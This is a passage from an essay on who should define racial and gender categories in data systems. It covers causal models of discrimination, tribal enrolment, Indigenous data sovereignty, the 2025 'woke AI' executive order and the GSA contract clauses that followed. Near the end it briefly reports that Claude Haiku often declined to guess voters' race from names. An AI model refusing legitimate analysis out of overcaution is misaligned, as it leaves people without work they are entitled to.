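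Defenders of causal models have tried to answer the modularity argument. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (Weinberger, 2023) argues that discrimination experiments change a signal of race, such as a name, so nobody has to imagine changing a person's race. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) objects that if names, schools and wealth are all only signals, little remains of race except looks and ancestry, a view of race that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would not accept.

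Mossé and colleagues propose a different solution, which they explain with a bird trained to peck at anything red. Changing an object from red to blue always changes its shade too, perhaps from crimson to cyan, but it still makes sense to say that the bird pecks because the object is red. Colour and shade belong in two models, one more general than the other, connected by a rule. In the same way, a general model can include race, and a detailed one can include the names, schools, looks and ancestry that make it up. Changing someone's race in the general model then means changing some of those details.

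This works well if every such change has the same effect, as it does for the bird. But employers might react differently to a change from "Greg" to "Jamal" than to a change from Harvard to Howard, a historically Black university. Mossé and colleagues accept that researchers have to find out whether the effects are similar enough, and that choosing which details to change is partly a moral decision.

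They give the example of *Bostock v. Clayton County*, in which an employer fired a man for being gay. The majority of the US Supreme Court compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept, and found sex discrimination. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired. Both comparisons change his sex, and a causal diagram cannot determine which one the law should use.

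The reply by Mossé and colleagues keeps causal tests usable but concedes much of Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument, since somebody has to decide what belongs to a category before measuring its effect. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection is weakest against an experiment with two application forms that differ only in a name or a ticked box, because this shows how an employer reacts to that difference. It is much stronger against estimates of how Black Americans would fare if their families had the same wealth and neighbourhoods as white families, because a society where that was true would be very different from the present one.

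### Replacing race with segregation

Benthall and Haynes (2018), in *Racial categories in machine learning*, would rather avoid race labels. They think designers face a dilemma. Software that ignores race will reproduce racial inequality, because race has already affected people's incomes and addresses. But software that uses race labels helps to keep alive categories that governments created to rank people. They propose measuring segregation instead:

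1. Record the features that lead people to assign others a race, such as appearance, class and national origin.
2. Add up these features for each neighbourhood.
3. Use principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the combination of features on which neighbourhoods differ most.
4. Score each person on that combination, and divide people into groups at a cut-off.
5. Check whether a lender or an employer treats the groups alike.

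Another version uses social connections in place of neighbourhoods. The dissimilarity index, the most basic measure of segregation, would not work here because it needs race labels. For each neighbourhood, it finds the gap between the share of the city's white people who live there and the share of its Black people who do. It then adds up the gaps and halves the total. If 80 per cent of white people and 20 per cent of Black people live on one side of a city, and the rest live on the other, the index is 0.6.

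Benthall and Haynes's method would not impose American categories on other countries, and it could reveal a segregated group that no census recognises. But they had not tested it, and they admit that its groups might not match any recognised race. The method would also need photographs or other information about people's appearance, which many people would mind more than ticking a box. And because class counts towards the score, it might put a rich Black family in the same group as its white neighbours, which would make it harder to catch a landlord who turned the family away for being Black.

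Hanna and colleagues object that race affects people's lives whether or not software uses the word, so replacing the word does not address the problem. They add that segregated housing may be a poor guide to how race works in the courts or in schools, and that people will treat a race-like group as a race anyway. Benthall and Haynes describe a case that supports this last point. Facebook let advertisers target Americans by "ethnic affinity", sorting users into groups such as African American and Hispanic based on their activity on the site. The company insisted that ethnic affinity was not race, but ProPublica found that advertisers could use it to keep those groups from seeing housing adverts.

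### Whether anything goes

Even if a category is valid only for a purpose, people cannot justify any category just by naming a purpose, because evidence can show that the category does not serve it, as it did with the software that used cost to measure need. The apartheid government presented its races as natural groups, but David Wong became white on his neighbours' word, so the scheme failed as a way of finding natural groups. It worked much better as a way of keeping privileges for one part of the population, but to defend it on that ground, the government would have had to defend the privileges.

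A measure can also serve an evil purpose well, as the map of Jews in Amsterdam did. The psychologist Samuel Messick argued that the consequences of using a measure are part of its validity. Jacobs and Wallach agree, and they think people should not use a measure where it would compromise their values. Some specialists in testing prefer to treat consequences as a separate, ethical question. Separating the two seems clearer for the map, because calling it invalid suggests that better data would have improved it.

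A category that is valid for one purpose is not necessarily valid for another. Florida's race codes are a good record of which box voters ticked, but anyone who uses them to study how the police treat strangers needs separate evidence that they are valid for that purpose.

People can still disagree about the purpose, and Jacobs and Wallach think such disagreements often look like technical ones. ProPublica called the COMPAS risk scores unfair because they wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. COMPAS's maker replied that a high score meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Researchers then showed that a system like COMPAS cannot meet both standards if the groups reoffend at different rates. Jacobs and Wallach see this as a dispute about what fairness is, and think that arguing about it in mathematics made it harder for defendants to take part.

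## Who should have the authority to define

Nobody asked the defendants scored by COMPAS what they considered fair. Suchman had made a similar complaint about The Coordinator when she asked its designers who "we" were. Her question is about the authority to define, which consists of the recognised powers to say which categories exist and to say who belongs in them. The same person rarely has both. Daniel can tick M on a form, but he can't add a box to it. The person, the group, the state, experts and the company that runs the system each have a serious claim to some of this authority.

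### The person

The case for letting people classify themselves rests on what they know and what they stand to lose:

1. Categories such as gender and race affect how others treat someone and how she thinks of herself.
2. She usually knows more than a clerk about the relevant facts, such as what her friends call her or where her grandparents came from.
3. If the entry is wrong, she suffers for it and the clerk does not.
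4. So when they disagree, her answer should stand.

India's Supreme Court reached this conclusion about gender in 2014, mainly on grounds of dignity and personal autonomy.

The second premise fails for some categories, because Suryani is no authority on which race a security guard takes her for. Some claims also harm other people. If a state reserves jobs for a caste, every false claim to belong to it takes a job from someone else. A defender can accept both points and still presume that a person's word is correct. Anyone who overruled it would have to show that the category records something the person can't know, or that a false claim would hurt someone else. Under that rule, Facebook could still challenge an impostor, but it could not have rejected Dezbah Bahee's first name.

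The presumption does nothing about the other power. Suryani chose her own race code, but from a list that Florida's officials had drawn up.

### Being heard

The British philosopher Miranda Fricker gives a reason to listen to people about their own classification even when someone else makes the final decision. In her 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice*, she argues that we can wrong people as knowers, meaning as people who have knowledge and can pass it on.

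Testimonial injustice happens when a hearer believes a speaker less than she deserves because of a prejudice about people like her. Fricker's main example is the trial in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, in which a white jury in Alabama convicts Tom Robinson, a Black man, of rape, although the evidence shows he is innocent.

Hermeneutical injustice happens when someone can't make sense of an experience, or explain it to others, because her society has no concept for it and people like her have had little part in shaping its concepts. Fricker's example is Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s because of a professor's repeated advances. When she applied for unemployment benefit, she had to say why she had left. She had no name for what had happened, so she cited personal reasons, and the office turned her down. Later she met other women with similar stories,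 and the group settled on the term "sexual harassment".

Not every bad form involves one of these injustices. Testimonial injustice requires prejudice, and the Facebook reviewer who refused Chase Iron Eyes's tribal card may just have been following a list of accepted documents. Suryani has all the words she needs to describe herself, but the form has nowhere to put them. Another philosopher, Gaile Pohlhaus, describes a case closer to hers, in which marginalised people have the concepts they need but more powerful people refuse to use them, as Myanmar's government did with the word "Rohingya".

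Fricker's idea strengthens the case for consulting people. Winograd wanted to involve users because designs fail without them, but if Fricker is right, dismissing people out of prejudice wrongs them even when a design would work. Wood's case also suggests that asking people one at a time may not be enough, since she had to talk to others before she could say what was wrong. But Fricker asks only that hearers give speakers the credibility they deserve, so her argument supports a right to be heard, not a veto. Someone who lies about being a doctor, for example, suffers no injustice when people doubt her.

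### The group

Some categories are the names of communities. Being Cherokee partly means having ties to other Cherokee people, and ticking a box doesn't create those ties. False claims also harm the community when outsiders take grants or jobs meant for its members. Defenders of group authority conclude that the community should decide who belongs.

American law mostly lets tribes set their own rules for enrolment, which often require descent from someone on an old roll or a minimum share of Native ancestry, known as blood quantum. The census instead records the race that people report. In 2020 it counted 9.7 million people as American Indian or Alaska Native, alone or with another race, which is several times the number enrolled in tribes.

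These figures need not conflict, because one records how people identify and the other records citizenship. Disputes arise when someone treats one as evidence of the other. In 2018 Senator Elizabeth Warren released a DNA test that suggested a distant Native ancestor, and the Cherokee Nation answered that such tests are useless for determining tribal citizenship. Keeping the two separate also helps people whom no tribe will enrol. For example, a woman whose adoption cut her off from her family's records can call herself Native on the census without claiming a vote in tribal elections.

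The main objection to letting a group decide who belongs to it is that the group can treat its own people unjustly. In the 1970s Santa Clara Pueblo in New Mexico enrolled the children of men who had married outsiders, but not the children of women who had. Julia Martinez's children had grown up there and spoke the language but could not be members. In 1978 the US Supreme Court held that Congress had not given federal courts the power to hear her case, and stressed the tribe's right to govern itself.

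In 2007, Cherokee Nation voters limited citizenship to people with Native ancestry "by blood", which excluded most descendants of people Cherokees had enslaved. The Nation determined ancestry from rolls that federal officials had made around 1900 while dividing up Cherokee land. Those officials had listed many people with both Black and Cherokee ancestors only as freedmen. In 2017 a federal court ruled that an 1866 treaty entitled the freedmen's descendants to citizenship, and in 2021 the Cherokee Nation's own Supreme Court removed the words "by blood" from its constitution.

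Defenders of group authority can reply that the Cherokee court helped correct a problem that outsiders' lists had helped cause. This is a good answer for a nation that has courts and elections, but most groups have neither. Feminist philosophers disagree about who counts as a woman, and women have no council that could settle the question for them.

### Indigenous data sovereignty

Indigenous data sovereignty is the claim that Indigenous peoples have the right to govern data about their members, lands and cultures, whoever holds the data. Its supporters often cite the case of the Havasupai, a small tribe in the Grand Canyon. Around 1990, researchers from Arizona State University took blood samples from members to study diabetes, which was common in the tribe. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's ancient migrations. The migration research contradicted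 the Havasupai's account of their origins. The tribe sued, and in 2010 the university paid $700,000 and returned the samples.

The donors had signed consent forms, but individual consent protects a group poorly. A person's genes reveal something about her relatives, and a finding about the whole tribe affects members who never gave blood.

In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, published four principles, known by their initials as CARE:

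- **Collective benefit.** Indigenous peoples should gain from the use of the data.
- **Authority to control.** They should govern the data, including how it represents them.
- **Responsibility.** People who work with the data should be able to show how their work supports Indigenous self-determination.
- **Ethics.** Indigenous people's rights and wellbeing should be the main concern at every stage.

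The network meant these to complement the FAIR principles, which many scientists follow and which call for data to be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Data can meet all the FAIR principles even if the people it describes never agreed to share it.

First Nations in Canada had put similar ideas into practice long before. Since the late 1990s they have run their own national health survey under rules called OCAP, which stands for ownership, control, access and possession. They write the questions themselves and decide who may see the answers.

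The approach has limits. CARE has no penalties, so it works only where a funder, a university or a law adopts it. Group control can also conflict with what a member wants. The Navajo Nation has had a moratorium on genetic research since 2002, so researchers may hesitate to accept a Navajo woman who wants to join a cancer study. A tribe's own records also can't replace national statistics, because they don't show how its members are doing compared with everyone else. Brookings' *The Trump administration wants to eliminate census questions on race* argues that dropping those questions would harm Native Americans' rights and funding.

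### The state

If a pension or a school place depends on a category, somebody has to settle disputed cases the same way everywhere. An elected government is accountable to everyone the rule affects, including people outside the category. This is the argument for having the law define the categories it uses.

But states have also done the worst harm with categories, and elections protect small groups badly. Transgender people are about 1 per cent of American adults, and the rules for the sex marker on their passports changed four times between 1992 and 2025. *The Digital Faces of Oppression and Domination* (Naudts, 2024) applies the political philosopher Iris Marion Young's ideas to data-driven systems. For Young, justice includes self-determination, which means people can take part in making the rules they live under, and she calls the lack of it domination. Voting every few years gives people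 little say in which questions go on a form.

Defenders of state authority answer that courts and constitutional rights exist to protect minorities, and that no one but the state can make a landlord or an employer comply. They can also argue more narrowly that a state can decide what a word means in a statute without deciding what anyone is. The UK Supreme Court said it was doing only this when it interpreted "woman" in the Equality Act.

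Safety rules that depend on sex are a hard case because a mistake can injure someone. X-rays can harm a fetus, so hospital staff have to find out whether a patient might be pregnant. If the rule covers only "women of childbearing age", staff will miss Daniel if his record has an M. In 2017 British regulations adopted the phrase "individuals of childbearing potential". Authority is fairly easy to divide here. Experts know why the rule is needed, the state makes it binding, and the patient knows whether he could be pregnant. The drawback is that staff may have to ask some men an odd question. Supporters of sex-based records can fairly say that a reliable record of sex at birth would also have shown staff that they needed to ask Daniel.

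Deciding who may enter a women's refuge is much harder, because the danger comes from other people. Those who want admission by sex at birth argue that men commit most violence against women, that staff cannot verify anyone's identity, and that residents who have fled men need a rule they can trust. Those who want staff to judge each case argue that transgender women are often victims of men's violence too, and that refuges already assess the risk each resident poses. Evidence could narrow this dispute, but part of it is about how to share a risk between two vulnerable groups. Neither self-identification nor expertise entitles anyone to decide that for everyone else, so the decision should fall to legislatures and courts.

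### Experts

One argument is that experts should define categories wherever evidence can settle the question, because they know the evidence and can catch one another's mistakes. In 2013, for example, the US Food and Drug Administration halved the recommended dose of the sleeping pill zolpidem for women because they cleared the drug more slowly than men.

The history of psychiatry is the obvious objection to leaving definitions to experts. American psychiatrists classed homosexuality as a mental disorder until December 1973, relying largely on studies of patients, who had sought help because they were unhappy. Gay activists disrupted their conferences, and in 1972 a gay psychiatrist, John Fryer, addressed one in a mask because he feared for his career. After the American Psychiatric Association dropped the diagnosis, opponents forced a ballot, and 58 per cent of voters upheld the decision.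 Psychiatrists would not vote on a question they could settle by measurement, such as how fast a body clears zolpidem.

Defenders of expertise can reply that psychiatrists had research to justify correcting themselves when they stopped classifying homosexuality as a mental disorder in 1973. The psychologist Evelyn Hooker had found in 1957 that experts could not tell gay men's results on personality tests from straight men's. But her findings had been in print for sixteen years by then, and they got a proper hearing only after gay people protested. Experts are well placed to judge whether a category is valid for a purpose, but that gives them no special right to choose the purpose.

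### The company

A company builds its system, pays for it and answers for it in court. It can also detect abuse that no single user could, such as one person running hundreds of accounts. Users accept its terms and can leave if they dislike them, so on this view Facebook may have a naming rule just as a restaurant may have a dress code.

The weakest premise is that users can leave. Preetha G's 27,000 followers were on Facebook, and she could not take them with her. Companies also have customers besides their users, and Facebook kept offering advertisers the categories "men" and "women" after its profiles listed more than fifty genders. A defender can answer that these are reasons to regulate companies or help their competitors, since someone still has to run the site.

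Companies do need to decide cases of impersonation. If a man opens an account in the name of a well-known doctor and sells fake cures, the company cannot rely on his word, because the doctor has a claim to the name and patients may be harmed. The company can act faster than a court and has evidence such as when and where the account was opened. But it only has to decide whether he is the doctor, which doesn't require a view on what names look like. Meta's rule that people use their everyday names would not stop a swindler who called himself John Smith, and it might flag a doctor whose surname was Thunder Horse.

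### The American order on "woke AI"

A government can also use its spending to influence how companies' products describe people. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order President Trump signed on 23 July, allows agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and "ideologically neutral". Truth-seeking models answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty. Ideologically neutral models do not slant their answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. Their developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

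The administration reasons that AI has to be accurate because Americans will rely on it to learn and find information, and that some developers had put a social agenda first. The order cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers. It also cites a model that would celebrate the achievements of other races but not those of white people, and another that told a user not to misgender someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. It says the government should hesitate to regulate what companies sell to the public, but has a duty not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reports that David Sacks, who helped design the order, called it a standard of truthfulness and said that, of the biases it was meant to address, "really DEI is the main one".

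The order does not define race or sex, but its opening section counts certain ideas as DEI, including critical race theory, unconscious bias, systemic racism and what it calls "transgenderism". Haslanger's definition of race by hierarchy would probably count as DEI too. Byrne's definition of "woman" and the colour-blind view of the state would not, though many people also consider those ideological. If an official asks a model whether Daniel is a man, a neutral answer would describe the disagreement without taking a side. The list is also in some tension with the demand for truth. Someone who asks whether American employers favour white-sounding names should hear about Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, whatever theory people use to explain its results.

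Rozenshtein (2025), in *Evaluating the “Woke AI” Executive Order*, argues that the order is probably constitutional because a government may specify what it buys, though it may not use a contract to control what a company says to everyone else. Developers could object that they can't afford separate models for the government and the public, so the order would change both. Rozenshtein thinks two features of the order weaken this objection. It bans only judgments that developers build in on purpose, which they can adjust late in training. It also lets vendors comply by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question.

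Rozenshtein also separates two kinds of neutrality. The strong kind would require a model to favour no values, which is impossible because every choice of training data favours some. The weak kind requires a model not to press firm opinions about contested subjects on people who did not ask for them. He thinks a government can reasonably want the weak kind, though he calls the mention of DEI gratuitous.

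Critics doubt that the government wants neutrality. Brennan Center's *How Trump's AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025) argues that companies would have to conform to the administration's own ideology. R Street, a free-market think tank that liked much of the administration's AI plan, raised concerns about overreach in *Trump's Woke AI Efforts Should Focus on the Real Problem*. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that officials have applied the rule unevenly. Her organisation and others complained that Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, had promoted claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and repeated Holocaust deniers' talking points. She reports that agencies nevertheless kept expanding its use.

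The rules have changed several times since the order:

- In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which repeats the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". Vendors have to supply documents about the model and give users a way to report biased answers. Agencies may also ask for the results of bias tests, such as pairs of political questions.
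- In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which arranges contracts for much of the government, was consulting on a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The draft named diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma again, and let officials test models with benchmarks they did not have to disclose.
- In August Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported industry complaints about a later draft. A contractors' coalition said that companies which only supply someone else's model cannot guarantee its neutrality.
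- At the end of September the agency issued a final version, which took effect on 19 October. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the ban on partisan judgments has gone, and that contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to get factual answers from the model. Officials may still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and stop using a model at any time. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, adds that formal rulemaking will follow.
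- On 20 October the Pentagon told its buyers that they had to comply with the order, and gave them template contract language, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.

The March draft also barred models from refusing an analysis because of a company's own policies. Claude Haiku often declined to guess voters' race from their names. Under that draft, such a refusal could have put a supplier in breach of its contract.

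The contract language has become milder, but officials still choose what to test for and can drop a model whenever they like, so they can object to its account of race or gender even if the contract doesn't define which accounts are objectionable. To be safe, suppliers may avoid more than they were asked to. Route Fifty's *Trump’s order to remove ‘woke’ AI from government may have ‘downstream impacts’* (2025) notes that the government buys enough for the policy to affect the whole industry. A later administration could use the same clause against ideas that this one favours.

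### What practical remedies achieve

A free-text answer comes closest to letting people both define the categories and choose their own, since they can name one that nobody listed. Someone must still code the answers, and in the 2020 American census the coding produced much of the reported increase in the multiracial population. An office that uses free text could publish its coding list and show people how it coded their answers, so that they could object.

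Letting people tick several boxes would suit Suryani, but analysts would still have to decide how to count her. Suppose that of 100 people, 10 tick only Black, 5 tick Black and Asian, and nobody else ticks Black. The Black share is 10 per cent if analysts count only single answers, 15 per cent if they count everyone who ticked the box, and 12.5 per cent if they split each mixed answer in half. In 2000 the American government told civil rights enforcers to count people who ticked White and one minority race as members of that minority. That rule suits a search for discrimination, but it would be a strange way to describe how people see themselves.

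If a system has separate fields for separate purposes, different parties can have authority over each one. A clinic could store the name a patient wants staff to call out, the organs the patient has, and the sex on the patient's insurance papers. The patient would decide the name, an examination could check the organs, and the insurer's records would settle the sex listed for insurance. The drawback is that a longer record reveals more about the patient if it leaks.

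Appeals work well for people who have been put in the wrong category. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except the smallest, to give reasons when they suspend an account, to handle complaints, and to accept that users may go to an outside dispute body. These rules could have helped Lil Miss Hot Mess and Dana Lone Hill. Appeals do much less for people who object to the categories themselves. Under apartheid, South Africa's appeal boards could only move a person from one race to another. An appeal body would be more useful if it had to report repeated complaints to whoever writes the categories.

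It is best not to collect information that nobody has a good use for, which may be true of gender on voter forms. But leaving it out does not stop anyone from guessing, and it makes discrimination hard to prove. This approach is hardest to apply to discrimination audits, which need data that many people have good reason to withhold.

*Fairer Algorithmic Decision-Making and Its Consequences*, by Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together technology companies, researchers and campaigners, reports that company lawyers tend to advise against asking for demographic data, and that self-reported answers are often incomplete and unrepresentative. It also warns that companies that have the data may misclassify people, misuse their answers, or control what counts as bias.

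Apple tried a compromise when it let people in some American states store their driving licences on their iPhones. It wanted to know whether the process worked worse for some groups. Partnership on AI's *Eyes Off My Data* describes its method:

1. Users chose whether to share their demographic data.
2. Their phones did the analysis, so that no central database held the individual answers.
3. The system added random noise, which makes it hard to work out any one person's answer from the totals.
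4. Apple limited how long it kept the data to 90 days.

This protects people much better than a permanent race column would, but the results still depend on who agrees to take part. Suppose the process wrongly rejects 60 out of 1,000 people in a group. If 40 per cent of the rejected people share their data, and 20 per cent of the others do, Apple will see 24 rejections among 212 people. It will estimate a failure rate of 11 per cent, when the true rate is 6 per cent.

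Partnership on AI discussed the method at two meetings with specialists in responsible AI, fairness and social inequality. The specialists favoured careful data collection, but said that besides protecting privacy, companies need to spend time and money working out what they mean by fairness. The organisation had also consulted advocacy groups for its earlier paper. Advocates can pass on what the people they work with tell them, but neither they nor the specialists could agree to anything on behalf of the iPhone users whose licences Apple might reject. First Nations can make such agreements about their health survey because they have their own governments.
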